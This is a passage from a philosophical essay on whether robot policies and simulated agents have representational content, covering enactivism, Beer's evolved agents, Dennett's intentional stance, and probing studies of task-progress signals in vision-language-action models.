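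Harnad can explain abstract content as combinations of grounded symbols. This works well for "travel mug" but poorly for "seven", because it is hard to say which sensory categories make up a number. Bickhard proposes that some minds can interact with their own processes as well as with the world. If a robot gives up after three failed grasps, its behaviour has the property of being threefold, which a second process monitoring the grasping process could detect. The same idea would suit a feature named "task nearly done", which is about the robot's own progress.

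Pak makes the more radical claim that abstract knowledge is really about how we interact with the world, and that knowledge in the traditional sense may not exist. This is close to the view that there are skills but no content. It also seems to describe something other than abstract knowledge, since someone who proves that seven is prime has not learned anything about how to move.

A mug in a closed cupboard is a milder difficulty. On these views, content depends on what would happen if the agent acted, so a state can indicate that opening the door will bring the mug into view and that reaching will then produce resistance. Stars are no harder to account for, because looking is a form of interaction and Choe's agent never touched anything either. Dinosaurs are harder because nobody can interact with one. We can interact with fossils and with people who talk about dinosaurs, but appealing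 to this makes content depend on other people's words again. That dependence is compatible with a theory of first meanings but harder to reconcile with a theory of all meaning, which would have to explain how the words of people who know about dinosaurs give a listener content about them.

### Whether prediction is only more correlation

Sceptics also object more generally that an agent that learns how its sensations change when it moves has learned only a regularity between two sets of signals. If correlation with a mug is not enough to make a feature mean "mug", correlation with a mug and a motor command may not seem enough either, because it only adds another correlation.

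Part of the answer is that acting lets an agent separate causes that are mixed together when it only watches. Suppose demonstrators lower the arm only when it is above a mug. In their recordings, a mug always grows larger in the wrist camera as the arm descends, so a network trained to predict the images might predict a mug wherever the arm is lowered. A robot that lowered its arm at random places would soon correct this error. In the notation of Buhrmann and colleagues, the recordings contain ds/dm along the demonstrators' paths, while the robot's own trials provide something much closer to ∂s/∂m.

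This makes the agent's information more accurate but doesn't turn it into anything more than information. A model that predicted every image perfectly and did nothing with its predictions would satisfy Level 1 of Baker and colleagues' scheme but not Level 3. Interactivists have a stronger reply, because they also require the agent to use its indications to choose between actions, and require failed indications to affect what it does. These requirements concern use and error, which correlation alone cannot provide.

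The sceptic can still ask why the movements had to be the agent's own. If one robot lowered its arm at random places and a second learned from the log, the second would have the same data as the first. Defenders often cite a 1963 experiment in which kittens that walked learned to use their eyes better than kittens that rode along passively. But the two groups shared only what they saw, whereas the second robot would also have the first robot's commands.

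## The view that the agent has skills but no content of its own

People can ride a bicycle without being able to explain correctly how they do it. A robot that has learned to close its gripper on a mug, from its own trials or from another robot's log, may similarly have a skill without having any internal states that are about mugs. The theories discussed so far assume that agents' internal states have content and try to explain where it comes from. Several roboticists and philosophers doubt that assumption, for reasons that differ more than they first appear to.

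The roboticist Rodney Brooks held that robots can do a great deal without an internal model of the world. This is a claim about engineering, and someone could accept it and still believe that animals have plenty of content. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, whose book *The Embodied Mind* (1991) introduced the term "enactive", tie meaning to life: things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that even living things have content, unless they have learned to take part in practices such as language. Readers often confuse these positions because all of them reject the idea that perception builds an inner copy of the world. But they differ over cases such as a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Varela and his colleagues hold that the bacterium lives in a meaningful world, Hutto and Myin hold that it has no content, and Brooks's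 claim doesn't address the question.

### Robots without a world model

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) divides a robot into parallel "activity producers" that each connect sensing directly to acting and exchange little with one another. In the robots he was reacting against, one module turned camera images into a description of the room, another used the description to plan, and a third carried out the plan.

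Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory in the late 1980s, collected drink cans from people's offices. The part that drove the robot up to a table sent the arm no message about a can. The arm began to search when the wheels stopped turning, and the fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert carried it off as if it had found the can itself. Although an onlooker would have said that Herbert was looking for cans, an engineer who searched it for a state that meant "can" would have found only signals that the wheels had stopped and that something had broken the beam.

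Brooks later complained that critics thought he rejected every kind of representation, according to an article with almost the same title as his *Intelligence without Representation*. He mainly objected to a single objective model in which the robot identifies each object and tracks it over time.

π0.7 fits his approach only in part. Nobody programmed a map of the kitchen into it, and it keeps working from fresh camera images, which suits Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model. But its backbone and action expert are two processing units that communicate through activations, the kind of division he wanted to abolish, and its prompt may contain pictures of the intended scene. Herbert shows that a robot can pick up cans without a state that stands for a can. It doesn't show that a large network trained on many tasks will have no such states.

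### Circles, diamonds and an agent that has to look twice

A full explanation of behaviour without inner models is hard to imagine in the abstract, so the cognitive scientist Randall Beer worked one out. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analyses a simulated agent that moves left and right while objects fall towards it, one at a time. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and the nearer an object is along a ray, the stronger the signal. Seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which are all connected to one another and drive two motor neurons. Leaving out a scaling factor on the sensory neurons, the state sᵢ of each neuron changes as

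τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(sⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

where τᵢ determines how slowly the neuron responds, wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, θⱼ is a constant, and Iᵢ is the signal from a ray, if the neuron has one. The function σ is the same one as in linear probes. The object's position relative to the agent changes as

dy/dt = −3 and dx/dt = 5(o₁₃ − o₁₄)

where o₁₃ and o₁₄ are the outputs of the motor neurons. If the outputs are 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the agent moves sideways exactly as fast as the object falls.

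An evolutionary algorithm chose the connection strengths and other constants. It scored each candidate agent on 24 falls by how close the agent ended up to the circles and how far from the diamonds. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent on those falls and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 falls from random starting positions.

The agent senses with only seven rays, so a single snapshot taken early in the object's fall hardly distinguishes the two shapes. The agent first moves to centre the object in its view, then scans back and forth across it. The swings shrink until the agent comes to rest below the object if it is a circle, but if it is a diamond, the agent pauses after its second change of direction and then moves away.

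Beer tested what the agent responds to by changing the objects. Adding a corner at either side of a circle made the agent avoid it, while adding the corner that points down made little difference. With ellipses, wedges and flat lines, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33 units. The circle is 30 units wide and the diamond about 42. Someone applying Neander's theory might therefore propose "narrow object" as the content and look for the state that carries it.

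Two further results make such a state hard to find. When Beer held objects still at different heights, the agent's response to each shape depended on the object's distance, and at close range it was the opposite of the normal response.

| Height of the stationary object | Circle | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or 175 | agent centres it | agent centres it |
| 150 to 100 | agent scans it | agent scans it faster |
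| 75 | agent centres it | agent avoids it |
| 50 | agent avoids it | agent centres it |

In normal trials the agent never faces the situation in the bottom row, because by then it has already caught the circle or moved away from the diamond. Its evolved network produces the right behaviour only in combination with an object that keeps falling.

Beer also swapped one shape for the other partway through a fall. The agent was largely committed to catching a circle during the first scan, uncommitted during later scans, and committed again each time it changed direction. It therefore had no single moment of decision, before which swaps would change the outcome and after which they would not.

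He therefore treats the agent and the falling object as one system. The states of the 14 neurons and the object's two coordinates, sixteen numbers in all, describe it completely. When he plotted the object's position against the output of one interneuron, trials that began with the object on the left formed one bundle of paths and trials that began on the right formed another. The bundles wind around each other as the agent scans. For circles, they cross three times and then merge at the centre, where the agent catches the object. As the objects become more like diamonds, the bundles unwind and end up far apart.

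This picture explains why the agent mostly avoids shapes that are 60 or 70 per cent of the way from circle to diamond but often mistakenly catches those at about 85 per cent. A simple width detector would not be expected to make this mistake. In Beer's plots, the bundles for the 85 per cent shapes have unwound just far enough to merge at what used to be their third crossing.

Beer found no circle detector or corner detector among the interneurons, and no combination of their activity that served to represent width. He compares a wrong catch to a dropped ball in juggling, where the pattern breaks down but nothing has been misrepresented. The comparison suits this agent, but the system still contains information about width, since the outcome depends on width. Some of that information may at times be in the agent's position, so a probe trained on the neurons alone could miss it. Similarly,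 the posture of a robot arm that has started towards the left-hand mug shows which mug it is reaching for.

He doesn't claim that this is true of every agent, and he is willing to call internal states representations if researchers can reliably find ones that make sense as stand-ins for goals or surroundings. Features such as Ahmed and colleagues' "gripper near the bowl" are candidates for what he looked for and didn't find. His agent had 14 neurons and a single task. A network that has to combine many objects with many instructions may benefit much more from states that stay the same across combinations.

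### One agent, two descriptions

Beer and Paul Williams (2015) later analysed an agent with a harder task. The agent cannot move while it watches the first object fall. It then has to catch or avoid a second object depending on which of the two is larger, so it must retain something about the first object after that object has gone.

They described this agent once with information theory and once with the mathematics of dynamical systems. The central quantity in information theory is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

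I(C; N) = Σ p(c, n) log₂ [p(c, n) / (p(c) p(n))]

Here C could be the size of the first object and N the activity of a neuron at some moment. In a simplified case, if the first object is equally likely to be small or large, and a neuron is highly active after 90 per cent of large objects and 10 per cent of small ones, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. Beer and Williams calculated such quantities moment by moment, which let them follow how information about each object moved between neurons and combined into a response.

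The dynamical description traces the network's path through its possible states and shows where, at each moment, the network would settle if its input stayed constant. Early in the second object's fall, the network is heading towards the same resting state in every trial. As the object comes closer, that state is replaced by two, one leading to a catch and the other to avoidance, and the trials divide between them. The network doesn't have to reach either state, because its input keeps changing as it moves towards them.

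In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, a talk on this work, Beer calls the two theories "distinct mathematical lenses" and says the question should not be which is right. Both descriptions come from the same equations, so they can't disagree about what the agent will do. They also answer different questions. Information theory shows where a difference between trials is present, and the dynamical description shows how that difference changes the outcome.

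This counts against an argument, popular in the 1990s, that a system that changes smoothly and continuously has no representations. The smoothness belongs to one description of the system. In an earlier study by Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007), simulated agents had to learn which of two smells predicted edible food, and the rule reversed without warning. The activity of one successful agent's three neurons varied continuously, but at key moments it fell into separate clusters. From these clusters, the researchers derived a diagram of discrete states with two loops, one for each rule.

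But the informational description doesn't establish that the agent has content. A mutual information of 0.53 bits describes how often two things go together, which is Level 1 in Baker and colleagues' scheme.

### The hard problem of content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto and Myin argue that the only information scientists find in nature is covariation, as when the number of rings in a tree varies with its age. Content is something more, because it can be true or false. If a disease adds an extra ring, a forester who counts the rings will get the tree's age wrong, but the rings themselves are neither true nor false. Hutto and Myin conclude that an organism can't pick up content from its surroundings, because they contain none. They call the task of explaining how content could arise from covariation the hard problem of content.

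A teleosemanticist will reply that selection supplies what covariation lacks. Hutto and Myin agree that selection can explain why a frog's response is directed at flies and why snapping at a pellet counts as a failure, but they deny that this gives the frog a state that is true or false. They take the difficulty of choosing between "frog food" and "small, dark, moving thing" as a sign that the frog's state has no content, whereas most philosophers treat it as a problem about which content the state has. Hutto and Myin think scientists can study frogs just as well without attributing content to such states.

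Many philosophers would object that if the frog's response has a target and can miss it, the response already has a simple kind of content. Hutto and Myin would answer that something can go wrong without being false, as when a key fails to turn in a lock or a dancer misses a step. The first section's distinction between descriptions and orders gives this answer some support, since an order can't be false either. But an order to close the gripper is still about the gripper, so the comparison with orders leaves the frog's response with less content, but still some.

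Proponents of this view accept that people's mental states can have content. They think this content arises when people use public symbols and correct one another's use of them. Critics find this position unstable because the first people to do so would have had no content to start from. If their practices could produce content from skills alone, critics argue, it is less clear why a long history of learning or evolution could not.

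A VLA is an awkward case for this theory. Children learn to handle objects before they learn to speak in sentences, but π0.7's backbone was trained on people's words and pictures before it controlled an arm. If mastering public symbols were enough for content, the robot might have content about mugs because of its language training while its grasping remained a skill without content. Hutto and Myin would probably deny that it has mastered them, because taking part in a practice involves answering for what one says, and a policy that moves when it receives "pick up the peeler" isn't answerable to anyone. The features that Jin and colleagues found would then be parts of a mechanism for skilled movement. They would still affect the arm, but their names would reflect the researchers' interpretations more than anything about the robot.

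Beer looked inside an agent for states that stood for things, and a different result could have changed his mind. But if Hutto and Myin are right, no pattern of activations could show that a frog or a grasping policy has content, however closely the pattern correlated with objects such as mugs.

### Acting on what isn't there

In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio raised the best-known objection to explaining minds without representations. They pointed out that the favourite examples, such as robots that follow walls, involve things that are present and easy to sense. They called other problems "representation-hungry". Some of these require an agent to deal with things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as a peeler put away in a drawer. Others require it to respond in the same way to things that share no simple physical property. For example,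 an agent told to clear away everything valuable must pick out a banknote, a ring and a passport, which don't look alike.

In both kinds of problem, the present input does not seem to be enough to guide behaviour by itself. Something inside the agent has to supply what is missing, and Clark and Toribio think whatever does so deserves to be called a representation.

Beer admits that his circles and diamonds don't fully meet this challenge, since the object is always in view. Clark's own commentary, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, calls the analysis a tour de force but notes how ambitious Beer is in hoping to explain behaviour that seems, on the surface, well suited to a more traditional breakdown of the problem.

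Beer's main answer is that an agent needs only internal state to act on something absent. An agent whose state changes slowly enough will respond differently to the same scene depending on what happened earlier, and it can carry out a sequence of movements with nothing in view to prompt them. Internal state is far too common to count as representation, since even a wound-up clock has it.

This is correct, but it leaves out what the state does. In the agent that compares two objects, the state left over from the first object affects the response to the second in a way that depends on the first one's size, and the agent succeeds because of this. That comes close to satisfying Shea's conditions, which require a correlation to help explain how a system achieves its outcome. The clock's spring has no comparable role in a task that depends on matching something else.

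An enactivist can describe the leftover state as a changed readiness to move. After encountering a large first object, the agent is disposed to treat the second one differently, and the enactivist need not add that it remembers a size. This seems adequate for an agent with one task, but less so for an agent that uses the same state in many ways. Suppose a robot has seen someone put the peeler in the drawer. The same internal state might make it open the drawer when told to peel carrots, leave the drawer alone when told to fetch a plate, and search elsewhere once it finds the drawer empty. One could list a separate readiness for each case, but describing the state as representing that the peeler is in the drawer would predict all three behaviors and suggest new ones to test.

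Current policies face this problem less often than it may seem. π0.7's input includes some earlier camera frames, so a peeler that has just gone out of view may still appear in them. A proper test would hide the object for longer than those frames cover, keep it out of the text prompt, and give the robot several different tasks that depend on the object's location.

Tasks about value or ownership are harder for enactivists to explain as skills. Hutto and Myin can accept that these tasks involve content, because such categories depend on conventions that people learn through language. Their dispute with Clark and Toribio is then only about creatures and machines that lack language but act on absent things, such as a rat returning to a food store it can't see.

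### A robot with something to lose

Varela and his colleagues accept that there can be meaning in creatures without language, but they think most accounts of it start in the wrong place. Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana had earlier introduced the term *autopoiesis* for the way a living cell keeps producing the molecules and the membrane that make it a cell. Sugar is food only for an organism that needs it. For a bacterium that feeds on sugar, swimming towards it is the right thing to do, and this standard of right and wrong comes from the bacterium's own need to stay alive.

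Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone gives a system no reason to prefer one way of surviving to another, because a system either keeps producing itself or it doesn't. He added the requirement of adaptivity, which means that the organism must register that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and change its behaviour before it reaches them. Things can then be better or worse for it while it is still alive. *On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive* uses a similar idea to argue against the assumption that dynamics alone can make a system cognitive. In that paper, what has to be preserved is a network of sensorimotor patterns that depend on one another for stability. This seems to leave more room for artificial agents than a definition based on metabolism would.

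By this standard, Beer's agent is skilful but nothing matters to it, because if it misses a circle, the trial ends and the next one begins.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) separates the question of whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether the standard it uses is its own. The paper argues that a supervised learning system meets neither condition, because people supply the correct outputs and the system can't judge its own outputs without them. This applies to a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations. A reinforcement learning agent is better able to evaluate its behaviour, since it finds out from experience whether a course of action led to reward, sometimes much later. But the standard still isn't its own, because someone else wrote the reward function. This is a notable concession, since Sutton is one of the founders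 of reinforcement learning.

If meaning requires that something be at stake for the agent, then a robot policy with no needs has no meanings, no matter how good its features look or how many mugs it has moved. Training it on better demonstrations or millions of its own trials wouldn't change that.

One response is to let the agent find value in its interactions and not in the states of the world that it reaches. Hadfi (2018), in *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, tested an algorithm of this kind in a maze of 8 by 10 cells. The agent has no map. It has four basic interactions: stepping forward, trying to step and bumping into something, turning left and turning right. When one interaction follows another, it stores the pair. Later, if it has just enacted the first half of a stored pair, the second half becomes a candidate for what to do next. It ranks candidates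 by

proclivity(i) = r(i) × P(i)

where r(i) is how much the agent values the interaction and P(i) is how likely it is to succeed. A successful step is worth 10, a bump −1 and a turn −0.3. If a step has followed a left turn successfully three times out of four, its proclivity after a left turn is 7.5. The agent then tries the interaction it has chosen and records what actually happened. If it intended a step and got a bump, it has failed by a standard that it can apply itself, which is close to what Bickhard asks for.

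The agent learned to bump into walls less often. Hadfi compared its foraging with that of an agent that used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and received rewards for reaching food. With the shortest foresight, the enactive agent scored between 50 and 60 and the Q-learning agent scored about 20. The enactive agent lost this advantage as the allowed sequences grew longer, because it got stuck in long routines. Choosing at random half the time helped it escape them.

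Hadfi calls the agent's values intrinsic because they attach to interactions rather than to places. But he chose those values himself, and he says that programming such an agent means finding the values that produce the desired behaviour. The agent doesn't need food. It collects food because walking has a positive value for it, and it would walk just as much through an empty maze.

Other researchers propose giving machines something closer to bodily needs. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, takes interoception, the sensing of one's own bodily condition, as a model. A robot would monitor internal variables vᵢ such as battery charge, temperature and strain on its motors, each with a preferred range, and subtract a penalty for leaving that range from its reward:

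r = r_task − λ Σᵢ ρᵢ Φ(vᵢ)

Here Φ grows as a variable moves out of its range, ρᵢ sets that variable's weight, and λ sets the body's weight relative to the task. The same variables could also make the robot more cautious or more exploratory as its condition worsens.

Suppose the preferred range for the battery starts at 30 per cent, the charge is at 15, and the penalty is 2.25. Assume also that recharging removes the penalty and earns nothing. If clearing a mug earns 2, the robot does better in that step by recharging, because 0 is more than 2 − 2.25. If a mug earns 3, it does better to carry on. Candia-Rivera hopes that such a design will stop success at a task from making up for a serious internal failure, but simply subtracting the penalty allows that trade unless the penalty is large enough, whereas no reward can keep a suffocating organism at its task.

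*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that the world must be able to change the agent's sensors, motors and policy, and that there must be states from which the agent can't return. A number that stands for damage isn't enough. In most reinforcement learning, a reset follows each run, so nothing is final. The paper argues that an agent under real threat would have reason to keep its options open, and measures this by empowerment, the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and what happens afterwards. A gripper whose four commands lead reliably to four different results has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the gripper jams and every command has the same result, its empowerment is zero, and a dead agent's empowerment is zero permanently.

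They also expect such agents to come to care for others, because other agents' abilities widen what each can do. This part of their argument is weaker, since it gives an agent a reason to look after others only while they are useful to it.

Present-day policies are far from vulnerable in this way. One set of weights can control many robots, and if an arm breaks, the weights are unharmed and can control the replacement. It is also unclear what would have to survive. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance for an artificial agent would concern its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned.

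The requirement that an agent have something at stake is also open to question. Having something at stake may explain why a bacterium cares whether there is sugar ahead, but it explains less well why the bacterium's internal state is about sugar rather than sweetness or a rising concentration, since all three descriptions fit what keeps it alive. And a person who loses all interest in staying alive still sees cups as cups, though an enactivist could reply that her body continues to maintain itself.

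Candia-Rivera uses the word "meaning" only for the engineered connection between a robot's surroundings, its internal variables and its actions. He does not claim to have created meaning in the full sense, and he says that artificial systems have no real concern for anything.

### Content as a useful description

Some philosophers think we need only a practical use of the word "represents", for both robots and brains. Frances Egan holds that the core of a theory in cognitive science describes which mathematical function a mechanism computes. Her usual example is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which a stage of processing smooths the pattern of light on the retina and computes a second derivative of its intensity. Saying that the output represents edges adds what Egan calls a gloss, which connects the mathematics to what we want to explain, how people see objects. In surroundings where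 the same values correlated with something other than edges, a different gloss would serve.

For the mug feature, the core would be the function the network computes from camera pixels, joint positions and the prompt, together with its effect on the motor commands. "Mug" would be a gloss for someone who wants to know why the table isn't clear. An engineer adjusting the gripper might find "close now" more useful, and neither gloss would have to be wrong.

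Daniel Dennett starts from the whole agent rather than its parts. We can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its design, but it is usually quickest to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move. He calls this the intentional stance. He thinks a system has beliefs if this stance reliably predicts what it does, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs. He also thinks the patterns that make such predictions work are real, so the choice of stance isn't arbitrary. Someone who ignored these patterns would need far more detail to predict the same behaviour.

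Dennett illustrates the consequences with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a certain state, and if a worthless metal disc of the same size produces that state, the machine has made an error. The owner then moves it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin that the mechanism can't distinguish from a quarter. After some years there, the same state is correct for the Panamanian coin and an error if a quarter causes it. Dennett sees no exact moment when the meaning changed and no hidden fact that would reveal one. He thinks human beings are in the same position, with evolution in place of the owner.

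Brooks came close to this view when he wrote that representations appear only "in the eye or mind of the observer". *Brooks*, a set of lecture notes on his paper, equates the remark with Dennett's intentional stance.

This deflationary view resembles enactivism in denying that a robot has content inside it for a researcher to discover, but the two disagree about who does have content. Hutto and Myin hold that a person who says there is a mug on the table has content and a grasping policy does not, whatever an interpreter finds convenient. Varela and his colleagues hold that sugar matters to a bacterium whether or not anyone is watching. Dennett recognises no such boundary, and would describe the policy, the bacterium and the person in the same way to the extent that doing so predicts what they do. Egan also disagrees with Hutto and Myin about the mechanism, since she accepts that the internal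 states of a frog or a robot can be vehicles in a computation and is deflationary only about what we say they represent.

Critics object that an interpreter can find a description useful only by having thoughts about it, and those thoughts need content. If they get it from a further interpreter, the explanation never ends. Dennett answers that a pattern that supports prediction exists before anyone predicts anything, so the interpreter's thoughts have content in the same way as the robot's. This stops the regress, but it makes content depend less on interpreters than the slogan suggests.

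Usefulness is still a demanding standard, because a label that helps nobody predict or repair anything fails it. The diagnoses that Ahmed and colleagues drew from OpenVLA's features mostly failed to match the simulator's record. A realist could blame the analysis and insist that better labels would capture the features' true meaning, while for Dennett, better labels would be ones whose diagnoses matched the record more often.

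## Whether a signal that can be read but is not used has content

Suppose a probe on a robot policy's activations shows how much of a task remains, and an engineer uses the reading to stop the arm when it gets stuck, but no later layer of the policy responds to that signal. Whether the policy represents its own progress depends on what representation requires. If carrying information is enough, it does, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that on such a theory probes bear directly on what a network represents. Others hold that a state represents only what the system uses it for. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from the philosopher Harding, which require a system to use the information in its activations to perform a particular task.

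Taken literally, the first position lets in too much. A policy computes a layer's activations h from its input x, and computation cannot add information about the mug that the input lacked:

I(mug; h) ≤ I(mug; x)

The raw camera image therefore carries at least as much information about the mug as any layer does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly concludes that, under a mild assumption, a language model's word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does.

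Defenders usually require the information to be in a format that a weighted sum can extract. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reconstruct the reasoning behind this requirement in neuroscience. A neuron can add up weighted inputs, so a linear classifier seems a fair substitute for whatever reads the signal inside the brain. The resulting rule, which they call the decoder's dictum, is that decoding information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that the dictum is false, because a linear classifier will use any difference it can find, whether or not the brain does. In one set of brain scans, classifiers identified the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65 per cent from an area that specialises in motion. Failure to decode information does not show that it is absent, either.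 Scans of monkeys did not reveal whose face an animal was looking at, even in areas where recordings from single cells showed that information clearly.

Some of these problems arise because brain scanners blur many neurons together. Researchers who study a robot policy can record every activation exactly. But they still fit the probe's weights themselves, and any given part of the policy may not combine the activations in the same way.

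### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, split the claim that a network represents something into three claims that researchers can test separately. They start with a quantity ζ, such as the height of the object that the instruction names, and a linear probe that estimates it from one layer's activations z:

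φ(z) = w·z + b

The probe's risk on K examples is its average error, where L could be the squared difference:

R(φ; D) = (1/K) Σ L(φ(zₖ), ζₖ)

The quantity is *weakly decodable* if the risk is low on new examples of the same kind as those used for training. A probe could meet this condition by using a shortcut. If the target was always the red mug in those examples, the probe could succeed by reporting the red mug's height regardless of the instruction.

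To test for *strong decodability*, the researcher applies some change T to the input, such as replacing "red mug" with "blue bowl", and works out what ζ should now be. The same probe must then output the new value without retraining. A probe that always outputs the mug's height will fail if the bowl is at a different height.

*Steerability* concerns behaviour. Here the researcher leaves the input alone and edits the activations:

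z̃ = z + [(ζ(T(x)) − ζ(x)) / ‖w‖²] w

Dividing by ‖w‖² makes the probe's reading change by exactly the intended amount. With w = (3, 4) and b = 0, for example, activations of (0.1, 0.05) give a reading of 0.5. To get 0.7, the researcher adds (0.2/25) × (3, 4) = (0.024, 0.032), and the reading becomes 3 × 0.124 + 4 × 0.082 = 0.7. The steering risk is then the average distance between the actions that follow the edit, π̃, and the actions that the policy produces when it really receives the changed input, π*:

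R_S = (1/K) Σ d(π̃ₖ, π*ₖ)

This standard is demanding because an edit that raises the mug's apparent height must make the arm move as if the mug were higher, and merely disturbing the arm doesn't count.

### Reading progress from π0.5

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied these tests to task progress, which they define as

τ = 1 − t/T

where t is the current step and T is the length of a successful demonstration. The value starts at 1 and falls to 0, so it is really the share of the time that remains. They used a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with 500 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate. Before fitting a probe, they averaged each layer's activations over all tokens.

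At layer 0 of the language backbone, the probe reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes trained on shuffled labels did much worse, even when they could compute more than a weighted sum. In a separate comparison on one task, a linear probe on π0.5's activations reached 0.81 on runs from outside the training distribution, while one trained on the raw observations gave values far outside the possible range. The network had put the information into a format that a weighted sum can use, though it cannot have added any. Transfer to new tasks was uneven. The best choice of eight training tasks gave an R² of about 0.85 on the remaining two, but the average over different choices levelled off near 0.37.

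The researchers then changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images and joint positions the same. The probe's output hardly changed. The probe had apparently relied on vision alone, so it failed the test of strong decodability.

They next trained a probe at layer 10 with swapped instructions among its examples. For each recorded moment they ran the network again with a different object's name and labelled the result τ = 1, meaning no progress, because an arm that is carrying a pear has done nothing about the apple. If z comes from the original instruction and z′ from the swapped one, training penalised

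[m(t) + φ(z) − φ(z′)]²₊

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. There is no penalty once the swapped reading exceeds the original by the margin m(t), which grows from 0.5 at the start of a run to 2.5 at the end. A further term tied the readings to progress. The new probe stayed near 1 under swapped instructions and followed progress under the original ones, but its R² was only 0.33.

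Bhardwaj and colleagues' conclusion that progress is strongly decodable doesn't follow from their own definition, which rules out retraining, because they trained this probe on the same change they tested it with. Their result is closer to weak decodability on a wider range of examples. A fairer test would train the probe on swapped nouns and then change something else, such as the positions of the pear and the apple. Their comparison also changes the layer and the training method together. The layer clearly matters, because even probes with the new training did not respond to the instruction at layers 0 to 4.

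It is also unclear what the second probe detects. Every swapped example had the same label, so the probe could predict it just by detecting that the named object doesn't match what the arm is doing. Such a mismatch signal would show that the instruction interacts with the scene at layer 10, but it wouldn't be an estimate of progress with the apple.

The label even conflicts with the policy's behaviour. When Bhardwaj and colleagues let the policy act on a swapped instruction, it reached for the original fruit in all ten runs. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, report other policies in which the instruction is readable but the arm does not follow it. If the aim is to measure progress on the task the policy is actually carrying out, the first probe, which ignored the noun, was the better measure.

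### Why the failed injection settles little

To test steerability, the researchers trained a probe at each of the backbone's 18 layers and injected progress at layer 0, along the direction of that layer's probe. They set the boost to 0.2, which is described as an amount of forward progress in the main text but as the value to reach in the appendix. The readings at later layers did not change. In five demonstrations with five injections each, the arm's next actions also did not come to resemble those from later in the demonstration. The researchers conclude that progress is not steerable, but acknowledge that they tried only one direction, one layer and one strength.

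The experiment has more serious weaknesses than its small number of runs. If the readings at later layers stayed the same, the injection never altered the progress signal there, so the experiment could not show whether the policy uses it at those layers. The experiment also did not test injecting any of the directions that respond to instructions, which the new training had found at most layers from about layer 5 onwards. The cameras still showed a pear on the table, and for tasks this short the current image mostly settles what to do next, so the policy may have little need of a progress signal. A task such as stirring a pot exactly five times would be a better test, because the view after the second stir is much the same as after the fourth. On Harding's criterion, the same signal could then represent progress in one task but not in another. *Representation in large language models* treats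 this dependence on the task as a drawback, because it makes claims about representation less general.

π0.5 "represents progress" if that means that a weighted sum of its layer 0 activations gives a good estimate of the time remaining in familiar tasks. The experiment gives no reason to believe that the policy tracks its progress to select actions, and the failed injection is poor evidence that it doesn't.

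Bhardwaj and colleagues admit that "progress" may be too generous a name for a quantity that researchers label by time. Their follow-up, *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), compares the probe's reading with the time that should remain if the run were an average successful one. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, the reading at step 100 should be about 0.5, and a reading of 0.8 suggests that the robot is stuck. In simulation, a randomly chosen failed run had a higher peak score on this comparison than a randomly chosen successful one about 91 per cent of the time. A signal that only measured elapsed time would never fall behind schedule, so this one must depend on something in the scene. The method was less consistent on a real arm, where its score for telling failed moments from successful ones was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy but 0.26 for pouring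 coffee beans (0.5 is chance).

A progress probe trained on PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5's developers started from, reached an R² of 0.69, compared with 0.83 for π0.5. PaliGemma doesn't control a robot arm, so it can't use the signal to move one. This is a very clear example of information that can be read from a network but plays no part in action.

### Networks in which reading and use come apart

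Researchers can test more directly whether a signal is used in a network that doesn't act. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten squares and rectangles. The network has a token for each patch of the image and a summary token that combines information from the whole image. They ran the network on an image with two objects and on the same image with one object removed, then copied activations from one run into the other to see whether its count changed.

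In the last layers, a probe on the patches that contain objects recovered the count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those activations had no effect on the answer. The count became equally readable from the summary token in the middle layers, but copying that token's activations changed the answer only at the end. Copying the patch activations probably had no effect because the summary token no longer takes information from the patches in the last layers.

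The middle layers showed the opposite mismatch. Huang and Chang copied the activations of the remaining object, which looked the same in both images, from the two-object run into the one-object run. The answer changed from 1 to 2, even though a probe could recover little about the count from those activations. With three or four objects, copying some of them moved the answer towards the larger count but did not reliably reach it. Something in those patches affects the count without being a count, and nobody has a good name for it. (A more powerful probe might have read more from them, since theirs were linear.)

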